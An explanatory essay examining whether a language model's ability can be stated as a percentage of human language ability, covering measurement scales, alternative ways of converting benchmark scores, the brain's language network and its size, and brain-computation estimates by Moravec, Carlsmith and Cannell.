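# Can a language model's ability be stated as a percentage of human language processing?

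## What would it mean for a model to have a percentage of human language ability?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and often train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The models learn mostly from human writing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains that this matters because political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts all produce text, so a network that gets better at predicting text also gets better at modelling what those activities produce. The output reads much like a person's, and people often compare the two by saying that a model has some percentage of human language ability, or that it matches some percentage of the brain's language areas.

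Nearly all such comparisons use the same few terms. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters; the largest models may now have trillions. People who compare models with brains by size usually match parameters to synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell acts on another. A FLOP, the usual unit for counting computation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition.

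People use three kinds of percentage. The first compares a model with the brain's size or computation. For example, GPT-3's parameter count is 0.035% of the 500 trillion synapses that Thompson (2021), in *AI + the human brain*, lists for the whole brain. The second compares a model's test score with a human score, so a model that gets 81 questions right where people get 90 would be at 90%. The third is the share of brain activity that a model predicts. The best-known example is the "up to 100% predictivity" that Thompson quotes from a 2020 paper by the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf and colleagues.

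### The parts of a percentage claim

To check one of these percentages, a reader needs to know the quantity measured in the model, the human quantity it is divided by (the human reference), the unit they share, and what zero represents.

The size comparison has a clear zero, a network with no connections, but it may lack a common unit, because a parameter and a synapse may not be the same sort of thing. Test scores have an agreed unit, the correct answer, but their zero is unclear. On a test with two choices per question, a person who cannot read the questions still gets about half of them right, so it is unclear whether zero ability corresponds to a score of 0% or 50%. The brain-activity figure compares prediction accuracies, not abilities. It divides the accuracy with which brain recordings can be predicted from a model's internal activity by an estimate of the highest accuracy that the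 noise in the recordings allows.

Claims that a model is close to human ability often lack a figure, a unit or a human comparison group. In *LLMs More Similar to the Human Brain Than We Thought*, Johnivan (2025) uses a headline that describes AI as "Close to Human Proficiency". The article describes a study in which researchers used electrodes inside people's skulls to record brain activity during 100 hours of conversation. They found that the recordings corresponded to the internal activity of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Johnivan gives none of the three elements, and the study as he describes it could not have supplied them because the researchers did not measure proficiency.

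A percentage can also be measured against something other than human performance. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports each model's result as a percentage of the highest mark that its marking scheme allows. Finding out whether a score of 80% is higher or lower than a literature student would get would require giving students the test.

Even a fully specified percentage of a human score measures performance on a test, and treating it as a percentage of language ability requires a further argument. Kearns observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers) as if they were the same thing as capabilities, and that "superhuman" in this literature tends to mean a score above average human accuracy on the questions. Yet paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem,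 can shift a model's score drastically. Kearns says users care whether a system can do mathematics, and much less about its score on any particular set of problems. The same distinction between score and ability applies to language.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose the test does measure language ability. The next question is what kind of numbers its scores are. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, without even agreeing on what measurement is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals to things by a consistent rule "measurement", and then asking which kind it was. He distinguished the kinds by what one can do to all the numbers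 on a scale and still have the scale serve its purpose.

The loosest kind of scale is nominal, like the numbers on football shirts, which players could swap freely. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could be renumbered 1, 10 and 500, and the scale would still rank them correctly, provided the harder mineral keeps the higher number.

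An interval scale, such as everyday temperature, also has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both rises are 18 degrees, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86. But the two scales put zero at different temperatures, so their ratios differ. 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Neither ratio describes the weather better than the other, because each depends on where someone chose to put the zero.

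A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so you can change its units only by multiplying by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. Length, weight, counts and absolute temperature all have ratio scales. In kelvins, 20 degrees Celsius is 293 and 10 degrees is 283, so the first temperature is about 3.5% higher than the second. Multiplying both numbers by a constant doesn't change that ratio. Phrases like "half as much" and "90% as much" therefore have a fixed meaning only on a ratio scale.

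*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces a later version of Stevens's classification, puts raw scores in the ordinal row and counts in the ratio row. A raw test score can belong in either row, because it is a count of right answers that is also used to measure an ability. 81 right answers are exactly 90% of 90 right answers, but as measures of the ability that produced them, the two scores may only rank the test-takers.

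Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used widely and well were ordinal, that psychologists mostly aspired to interval scales and sometimes built them, and that ratio scales of psychological magnitudes were rare. He did defend one ratio scale, the sone scale of loudness, which rests on listeners' judgments of how many times as loud one tone is as another. He saw no need to define zero for intelligence. But claiming that a model has 90% of human language ability requires a definition of zero, and it is not obvious which to choose. Zero could be the ability of a newborn, of a parrot, or of someone who guesses every answer at random.

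### One pair of scores, four percentages

In an invented example, people score 90% on a language test with two choices per question, and a model scores 81%. What percentage of the human level does the model have?

| Measure | People | Model | Model's share of the human level | A coin-tosser's share | Test score worth half the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 81% | 90% | 56% | 45% |
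| Accuracy after correcting for guessing | 80% | 62% | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| Log-odds of a right answer | 2.20 | 1.45 | 66% | 0% | 75% |
| Error rate (people's divided by the model's) | 10% | 19% | 53% | 20% | 80% |

By accuracy one divides 81 by 90 and gets 90%.

The correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and that blind guesses are right half the time. Someone who knows a share k of the answers then scores k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. This gives 0.80 for people and 0.62 for the model, a ratio of 0.775, or 78%. Setting the zero at a coin-tosser's score gives the same figure, (81 − 50)/(90 − 50). Developers use this formula for other purposes too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each benchmark result as (score − lower reference)/(upper reference − lower reference), so that the lower reference becomes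 0 and the upper one becomes 1.

Log-odds are the logarithms of the odds of a right answer. People get 90 right for every 10 wrong, so their odds are 9 to 1. The model gets 81 right for every 19 wrong, or about 4.26 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are 2.20 and 1.45, so the model's log-odds are 66% of the human figure. Log-odds are attractive because they stretch the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes and counts for far more on a log-odds scale than going from 50% to 51%.

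Last, the percentage can be based on mistakes. People make 10 mistakes in 100 questions and the model makes 19. Dividing the people's mistakes by the model's, so that a higher figure means a better model, gives 10/19, or 53%. The model answers an average of 5.3 questions per mistake, compared with 10 for people.

The last two columns of the table show how much the measures differ beyond the example. By accuracy, guessing by coin toss achieves more than half of the human level, so a model with exactly half would do worse than chance. By error rate, a model at half the human level would score 80%. The measures also differ above the human score. A model with every answer right would have 111% of the human level by accuracy, 125% after the correction for guessing, and an infinite percentage by either of the other measures.

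### Why the scores do not decide

More testing can't settle which of the four percentages is right. Ten thousand further questions would make the 81 and the 90 more exact, but would still leave four percentages. All four measures rise with the number of right answers, so they rank any set of test-takers in the same order, and no pattern of scores on the test could favour one measure over the others.

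More sophisticated methods have the same difficulty. Psychologists who design tests often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, report an unresolved dispute over the resulting ability scores. Some researchers think it is meaningful to say that one student's odds, or log-odds, of a right answer are twice another's. Others reply that the ability scale is a convenience, since any transformation that keeps the order of the scores gives an equally valid model.

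Both sides are partly right. In the simplest item response model, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. People's log-odds in the example are 2.20 and the model's are 1.45, a gap of 0.75. If every question were two units easier, and guessing is ignored, the log-odds would rise to 4.20 and 3.45, which correspond to scores of about 98.5% and 97%. The gap would still be 0.75, but the ratio of the model's log-odds to people's would rise from 66% to 82%. On a test one unit harder than the original, the ratio would be 38%. A statement about the odds on one given test is still meaningful, such as that the model's odds on the original test are 47% of people's. But as a measure of ability, log-odds are like degrees Celsius, because their ratios depend on where zero is set and their differences do not.

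Even plain accuracy depends on how the test is designed. Zhou and colleagues describe a common way of making benchmarks harder, which they call amalgamation. For example, an exercise might combine ten simple additions and give credit only if all ten are right. Each addition is as easy as it was alone, but there are more chances to make a mistake. If the questions in the invented test were grouped in tens this way, and mistakes were independent, people would get 35% of the groups right and the model would get 12%. The model would drop from 90% of the human level to 35% of it, even though it answered just as many individual questions correctly.

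The percentage also depends on which humans serve as the reference. If people in general score 90% and experts score 98%, switching the reference to experts lowers the same model's guess-corrected figure from 78% to 65%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes raising the upper reference in its comparisons as stronger models came along. It warns that changing the references changes the scale, so combined scores are directly comparable only under the same set of references.

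### An attempt at a true zero

Some researchers think one can build a ratio scale for what models can do. The most direct recent attempt, Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), gives models sequences to continue. One example is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, which lists the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. He uses a small language model to measure each item's difficulty in bits. Roughly, the difficulty is the lowest score of any hint that lets the small model continue the sequence correctly. A hint's score is how improbable its wording is to the small model, in bits, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model then needs. An easy item needs no hint and has a difficulty of only a few bits. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half of the items right.

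The scale works as he intended in one important respect. Across twelve models, success fell steadily as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), even though the difficulties were set without human scores or any of those models' results. The scale's zero and unit both come from how the items are constructed.

It is less clear whether the ratios hold. If the bits form a ratio scale, changing the measuring instrument should be like converting feet to inches, and the ratio between two models should stay the same. Hernández-Orallo reports, for each instrument, the difficulty at which each model's fitted success rate falls to one third. Calculated from those figures, the difficulty for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 is 55% of that for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under one instrument and 54% under another. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two figures are 49% and 70%. The instruments use different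 and fairly small sets of certified items, 51 and 38, so part of the spread may be chance. Hernández-Orallo considers the problem of dependence on the instrument only partly solved.

It is also unclear what "half" would mean on this scale, because each added bit doubles the search that a general problem-solving procedure might need to find the answer. A 95-bit item has half the bits of a 190-bit item, but the search it might need is shorter by a factor of 2^95. The scale does not yet give a percentage of any human ability, because no people took the test. If they did, the result would measure how well they find patterns in sequences, which is at most part of what people do with language.

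### Choosing by purpose

A practical purpose can supply the unit and the zero that the scores alone lack. Suppose a company sorts a thousand customer messages into complaints and other mail, at the same accuracies as in the example, and each misfiled message costs £5 to correct. People's mistakes would cost £500 and the model's £950. The unit is money, and zero means no mistakes and nothing to pay. For this company, the error rate is therefore the right measure, and 10/19, or about 53%, is the right ratio. If a missed complaint cost far more than a false alarm, the company would have to count the two kinds of error separately, and the 53% figure would no longer apply.

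Other purposes call for other rows of the table. An agency that earns a fixed fee for each right answer and loses nothing on wrong ones should use accuracy, since the model earns it 90% of what a person would. A teacher who wants to know how many answers a test-taker knew should correct for guessing, as long as the test-taker mostly either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

Log-odds are useful too, though in a less familiar way. Suppose an editor asks several advisers the same two-choice question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the advisers make their mistakes independently. According to probability theory, the editor should weight each vote by the log-odds that the adviser is right. The model's vote should then get 66% of the weight of a person's, and two such models that agree should outvote one person who disagrees. A coin-tosser's vote carries no information and gets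 no weight, so this scale has a true zero.

Each of these percentages is sound, but they are percentages of repair costs, fees, known answers or the weight of a vote, not of language ability. A company that publishes its 53% without mentioning the repairs omits the context that makes the figure true.

### School marks and percentiles

A critic could fairly reply that many useful measures are not ratio scales, and that language models should not be held to a stricter standard. Schools give marks even though nobody thinks a pupil with 80 marks in history knows twice as much history as a pupil with 40.

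Stevens wrote that, in strict logic, psychologists should not compute averages from ordinal scales, but he allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because in many cases it leads to fruitful results. He added that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Later writers objected that his typology was being applied too strictly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software leave old criticisms unanswered and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* describes earlier critics who correctly saw that the classical models of physical measurement mostly did not suit psychology, but wrongly concluded that no scientifically sound psychological measurement is possible.

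These replies justify averaging, ranking and modelling with imperfect scales, but they don't justify the 90%, because three other calculations from the same two scores give 78%, 66% and 53%. They do show that researchers would lose less than they might fear by giving up the percentage, since they could still average, rank and model with the scores.

The most useful remaining measure is probably the percentile, which is easy to confuse with a percentage. A percentage of the human level divides one score by another. A percentile gives the share of a group of people whom a test-taker outscores, so a model at the 50th percentile does better than half of those people, which is different from having half their ability. The two can differ widely. If everyone who took the invented test scored between 86 and 94, with an average of 90, a model that scored 81 is below all of them but still has 90% of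 average human accuracy. If a quarter of the people scored around 72 and the rest around 96, the average is again 90, but the same model is at the 25th percentile.

Stevens lists percentiles among the statistics suitable for ordinal scales, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change anyone's rank. All four measures in the table would give the model the same percentile. Zhou and colleagues mention a scheme by Morris and colleagues that uses percentiles of the human population to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like range. But a percentile depends heavily on who is in the comparison group, and it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Where people's scores are close together, a model can go from below everyone to above everyone by getting a few more questions right.

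School marks work in much the same way. They rank pupils on a given exam and show whether a pupil who sits comparable exams is improving, and a university can check whether applicants with better marks go on to do better. An examiner can also use them to set a pass mark. If it were 85 on the invented test, the average person would pass and the model would fail, whichever of the four measures was on the certificate.

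## Which part of the brain would a language model be compared with?

Two of the three kinds of percentage, those based on size and those based on brain activity, compare a language model with all or part of the human brain. Thompson's 0.035% for GPT-3 uses the whole brain. But much of the brain controls movement or processes vision, so it may seem fairer to use only the part that handles language. Neuroscientists can find such a part in most adults in about twelve minutes. Whether that part is the right reference depends on what one means by language.

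### Finding the language network

A language model would be compared with the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively when people understand or produce language. Researchers find this network by giving people a short task, called a localizer, during functional MRI (fMRI). The scan measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity and records them in small cubes called voxels.

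Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, used the most common localizer with 772 people. Participants read English sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words, one word or non-word at a time, at 450 milliseconds each. After every twelve, they pressed a button when a drawing of a hand appeared, which helped them stay alert. Each person read 48 sentences and 48 lists over two six-minute runs. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, give "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" as an example sentence and "u bizby acworrily mape las pome" as an example list.

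The researchers then look for voxels that respond more to sentences than to non-words. Seeing letters and staying awake contribute about equally to both conditions, so they mostly cancel out. The remaining difference should come from recognising words, working out how they fit together and combining their meanings.

The areas identified depend somewhat on the comparison. *A SENtence Supramodal Areas AtlaS (SENSAAS) based on multiple task-induced activation mapping*, an atlas built from 144 right-handed people, compares sentences with lists of real words, which also cancels much of the response to single words. It keeps only areas that respond more strongly on the left. But many other comparisons, including speech against the same speech played backwards, pick out nearly the same areas as sentences against non-words. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these areas respond to spoken, written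 and signed language, and are active when people understand sentences and when they produce them.

The language network's location varies from person to person. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, marked the 10% of voxels with the strongest language response in each of 806 people and overlaid the maps. The most widely shared voxel was marked in only 82% of people. In a second version of the atlas, which aligned the surfaces of people's brains, the highest overlap was 90%. The location is much more stable within one person. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports highly consistent locations across six versions of the localizer task.

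The language network doesn't have to be in the left hemisphere either. Fedorenko and colleagues note that in some healthy people it lies more in the right hemisphere, with no effect on their linguistic abilities, and that it can develop there after a stroke in early childhood.

The network is small. Wolna and colleagues searched the whole brain and found language-selective areas well outside the classic ones, including some in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Yet in the average person, the language-selective areas of the cortex and cerebellum totalled only 22.1 cubic centimetres, which they estimated at about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the nerve cells' bodies and synapses.

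The size of the language areas also varies a lot from person to person, at least as measured by the scanner. Going by the voxel counts that Lipkin and colleagues report, the middle half of their participants had between about 10 and 21 cubic centimetres of language areas in the left hemisphere. At least one had none that passed the statistical threshold. All the participants were healthy adults who spoke English, so a count of zero presumably reflects a weak signal rather than a missing language network. Differences in signal strength may also explain some of the variation among the other participants.

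### Evidence that the network is selective

An area that responds to sentences might respond to anything difficult or meaningful, so researchers find the network with the localizer and then give the same people other tasks. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) review the results in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. The network responds reliably when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes.

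Wolna and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 489 of their participants, who had to remember which squares in a grid of twelve had lit up. All five classic areas in the left hemisphere, and their five counterparts in the right, responded to language but little or not at all to the memory task. The researchers are cautious about the newly found areas because they tested them on only this one task besides language. Some may also respond to music or to meaning without words.

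Brain imaging shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones a person needs for it. Evidence of which areas are needed comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. In its most severe form, global aphasia, people can neither understand nor produce more than a small set of words. If arithmetic used the same machinery as language, all of them should be bad at arithmetic, but some are not. Mahowald and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. A more recent review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), adds algebra to the list.

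One such person is enough to show that an adult can calculate without a working language network, but not that anyone could have learned to calculate without language. Mahowald and colleagues point out that children who get access to language late are late in learning to reason about other people, and that adults' ability to represent exact numbers depends on knowing the words for them. The language network may therefore help people develop abilities that they can later use without it.

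### What a conversation needs besides the network

Suppose a friend rings to say that her sister has pulled out of their holiday a week before the flight. The listener's auditory areas pick out the speech sounds, whether or not the words mean anything, and the language network works out what the sentences mean. To follow the call, the listener also has to know that airlines rarely refund a ticket at a week's notice, remember what the sister said earlier in the story, realise that the friend is more upset about her sister than about the money, and perhaps work out how much one sister owes the other. Answering then uses areas that plan the movements of the mouth and tongue.

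Most of this happens outside the language network, which does not seem to track anything longer than a clause, according to Mahowald and colleagues. A different set of areas, the default network, follows the story, including stories told without words. Calculating who owes what engages the multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult tasks. The more damage people have there, the worse they do on standard tests of reasoning with new problems.

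Working out what the friend feels engages the theory of mind network, which has its own localizer. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* describes a version in which participants read some short stories about a person's false belief and others about a false physical state of affairs, such as the scene in an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require language processing, so the difference in brain activity between them comes mostly from thinking about minds.

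Knowledge of the world can also be lost separately from language. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can keep the ability to speak but no longer know, for example, that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they are tested with pictures. The boundary is less clear here than elsewhere. Fedorenko and colleagues hold that the language network stores the links between words and their meanings, while *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* describes widely dispersed regions beyond the core network that encode what words mean. Anyone counting the brain's vocabulary would have to decide how much of the knowledge associated with a word to count as part of it.

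### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use this division of the brain to distinguish two abilities. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" despite the singular "bedroom" just before the verb, and that "a beautiful five days" is good English although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. In people, formal competence depends on the language network, while functional competence also needs the other systems.

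They introduced the distinction to correct two mistakes. Some people read fluent text and assume that whatever produced it can think. Others see a model fail at arithmetic and conclude that it is a poor model of language, even though the human language network can't do arithmetic either.

The first version of their paper appeared in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The McGovern Institute's *What powerful new bots like ChatGPT tell us about intelligence* (2023) reports their conclusion that models had mastered the rules and patterns of language but were poor at using it in real-world situations. The 2024 revision, which also covers GPT-4, calls formal competence in English "near human-level" and functional competence patchy. Its evidence on formal competence includes a small model trained on about as much text as a child might hear. Given pairs of sentences, the model preferred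 the grammatical one 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from systems of 2020 to 2023, so it doesn't show how a current model would score. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three digits. Some models wrote passages like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." After researchers claimed that models could track false beliefs, a rebuttal soon showed that the models scored below chance under simple controls, such as telling a character where an object really was. Mahowald and colleagues thought that word prediction alone was unlikely to produce functional competence, and that developers would need further training or separate components. They never said that a model trained on language couldn't achieve it.

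The distinction has lasted better than the scores. Xie and Alanwar still separate language from thought in people, and call language models the best current models of the human language network. They also tested six models that take both pictures and text by giving them pictures and text that disagreed. The models leaned towards whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted at only 11% to 82% of an ideal observer's rate, and many of their answers copied the text. Combining words with what one sees is a basic part of using language in the world, so the models' functional competence still seems uneven in at least this respect. Xie and Alanwar note that researchers still disagree about whether language is the source of general intelligence or only an interface to it.

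### What each choice of reference leaves out

If the language network is the reference, a percentage covers roughly formal competence and leaves out much of what people mean by understanding. Mahowald and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the one-word utterance "Water!" The word's literal meaning is simple, but a hearer has to work out whether the speaker is dying of thirst, has spotted a stream or is calling a waiter. That requires the theory of mind network and some knowledge of deserts and restaurants. A model could therefore match the language network perfectly and still misunderstand what the speaker meant.

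If the whole brain is the reference, the percentage covers everything needed for understanding and much that isn't. Thompson's synapse count, for example, includes the areas used to balance on a bicycle. A text-only model has nothing that corresponds to those areas, and no one would say that this makes its English worse.

If other networks were counted along with the language network, it would be unclear how much of each to include, because they aren't dedicated to language. The multiple demand network, for example, is just as active during a puzzle with no words. The answer would also change with the task, because comforting a friend takes much more insight into other minds than following a recipe does.

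A language model holds general knowledge as well as grammar, so the parameters that make a verb agree with its subject are in the same model as those that store who first walked on the Moon. Dividing all of the model's parameters by the number of synapses in the brain's language network would compare a whole system with one part of another. A matched comparison would require identifying the part of the model that handles language alone.

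The language network is the better reference for a claim about grammar and word meaning. A claim about understanding requires comparison with a larger part of the brain, and nobody has established which regions that part includes.

### The dispute over a separate network

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain contains a separate language network. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter responding to Fedorenko and colleagues, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) think it implausible that such a network could comprehend text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat. They see the supposed language areas as hubs that coordinate a changing set of regions all over the brain, and argue that these other regions disappear from the results when researchers average over many kinds of language. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, likewise stress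 that language needs interactions across widespread networks, including structures beneath the cortex and the fibres that connect them.

Drijvers and colleagues also call the localizer circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for selectivity to language. The choice of contrast does shape which regions they find. But voxels selected for responding more to sentences than to non-words could also respond to a memory task, and those in the core network mostly don't. Wolna and colleagues also used separate scan runs to find the areas and to measure their response to sentences.

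Researchers can even find the language network without a language task. In *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020) looked for regions whose activity rises and falls together within one person's brain. One network they found covered the classic language regions and some others. When they then had people read, this network responded to meaningful sentences and not to non-words, while neighbouring networks responded very little or became less active.

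Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply to the letter, and Fedorenko returned to the argument in 2026 with Wolna and other colleagues. They accept that language can engage much of the brain. A description of a face can activate areas that recognise faces, and a horror story can activate the amygdala, which is involved in fear. But they argue that calling these areas language regions is misleading, because things other than language activate them too.

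That rebuts the claim that a distinct network is an illusion, but not every objection in the letter. Wolna and colleagues avoid averaging across people's brains but still average over dozens of unrelated sentences that people read silently in a scanner. Drijvers and colleagues want data from natural conversation, analysed with less averaging. Such data could still show that more of the brain contributes to ordinary comprehension than the localizer detects.

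Part of the disagreement is over what to call a language region, and the two sides could describe the phone call about the holiday in much the same way. But stating a percentage requires choosing a reference, and using all of the grey matter instead of 3.5% of it makes the reference nearly thirty times larger.

### Is "linguistic cortex" a tenth of the cortex?

In online forums, people who compare models with brains by size sometimes assume, as a middle figure, that "linguistic cortex" makes up about a tenth of the cortex. Measurements by Wolna and colleagues can be used to check this figure. They report the size of each person's own language areas and of the larger outlines within which those areas tend to lie across people.

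| What one counts | Volume (cubic centimetres) | Compared with average grey matter |
|---|---|---|
| Classic left-hemisphere areas, found in each person | 15.2 | 1.6% |
| All language-selective areas of cortex and cerebellum, found in each person | 22.1 | 2.3% |
| Group outlines around the classic left-hemisphere areas | 133 | 14% |
| Group outlines around all the language-selective areas | 251 | 27% |

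The last column is each volume divided by 942 cubic centimetres, Wolna and colleagues' average grey matter volume for the enlarged standard brain they used for their measurements. Their own estimate for the second row is the 3.5% mentioned earlier, so the exact share is uncertain, but both figures are far below 10%.

Counting only the cortex changes the language-selective share little. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex, at about 80% of the brain's volume. If the cortex also contains about 80% of the grey matter, and all the language-selective voxels are in it, 3.5% of the grey matter would be 4.4% of the cortex. Using 4.4% instead of a tenth would more than double a model's percentage in a comparison of size.

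The group outlines come closer to a tenth, though they exceed it. They are drawn large to catch the language areas of people whose brains differ, and in any one person more than nine tenths of the space inside them lies outside the language areas. An estimate of a tenth would have to include much tissue that the localizer leaves out, perhaps some of the areas for speech sounds, articulation and word knowledge. Including that tissue might be reasonable, but it would rest on a decision about what to count rather than on a measurement.

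A figure of 10% appears repeatedly in this research and could mislead a casual reader. Lipkin and colleagues marked the top 10% of voxels in every brain, and Wolna and colleagues took the top 10% within each outline to measure responses. The researchers chose these cut-offs, so they would have got 10% from any brain. MIT's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought* can add to the confusion by giving the areas in the 2026 study as about 5% of the adult brain's total volume, whereas the figure in the paper is under 5% of the grey matter. The areas' 22.1 cubic centimetres would be less than 2% of a whole brain of about 1,250 cubic centimetres.

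Even if we knew the network's exact volume, we couldn't work out its number of synapses from that alone. According to AI Impacts, the neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses about 44% of its energy, and the cerebral cortex contains only 10% to 30% of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts also knows of no convincing estimates of synapse density outside the cortex, where some of the newly found language areas lie.

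## Can size, computing power or training data supply the percentage?

Stating a model's size or computing power as a percentage of a brain's requires a figure for the brain in a unit that also applies to computers. Researchers worked out such figures long before language models existed, mostly to forecast when computers would be able to do what people do. Hans Moravec asked this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and his best-known method for answering it starts with the eye.

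### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because what it does is well understood and robots have to do something similar. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he describes its output as about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image and refreshed about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the brain.

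The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec scaled by the number of nerve cells instead and got 10 trillion. He switched to volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal cells. The cell counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only one trillion. A computer with 1% of a brain's power by volume could therefore have 10% or even 100% of it by cell count.

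The method is also hard to apply to language, because it needs a program that does the same job as the tissue. A language model is the obvious candidate for the brain's language network, but using one would assume that the two do the same job, so the model would score 100% whatever its ability.

### Counting spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares four methods of estimating the answer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that counts signals between nerve cells. When a nerve cell fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second.

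The simplest way to convert spikes into computation is to count one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. The spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that change with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival to cover other processes, such as the gradual change in voltage after a spike and the changes in synapses during learning. His range for the whole brain is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough for a computer to do any task a brain can do, given the right software.

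A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would have 10,000% of the brain's computing power by the lowest estimate in this range and 1% by the highest. The range itself depends on Carlsmith's choice to count only the moments when a spike arrives. A simulation that had to update every synapse every millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP a second. He also cites an estimate of 10^43 for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules in the brain.

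Better neuroscience could narrow the range, but Carlsmith has another reason not to treat his figure as the brain's equivalent in FLOP. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the work of the steel, but fewer might do. The number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge is unclear until the builder says what the number is for. Carlsmith's figure is likewise an amount of computation that should be enough, which is useful to someone deciding whether a computer is too small for a task. Dividing a model's computation by this figure gives the share of that amount the model uses. The share may be small because the model is weak or because the figure is higher than necessary.

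### GPT-3 and "linguistic cortex"

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI forecasting, published a table comparing brains with neural networks. It has a row for GPT-3 and one for "linguistic cortex", which he takes to be about a tenth of the brain (measurements of the language network give a smaller share). The comparison is out of date, but it shows every conversion needed to state a model's ability as a percentage of human language processing.

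Cannell estimates the brain's storage at 10^15 bits, from 200 trillion synapses at about 5 bits each, and assigns a tenth of that to linguistic cortex. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about 3 × 10^12 bits. Learning adjusts the strength of both synapses and parameters, but there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Moravec allowed 8 bits per synapse, while estimates that Carlsmith collected run from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7. These figures cover only a synapse's strength, and which cells it connects is also information. Identifying one of the roughly 20 billion cells in the cortex takes about 34 bits, more than any of these estimates for strength.

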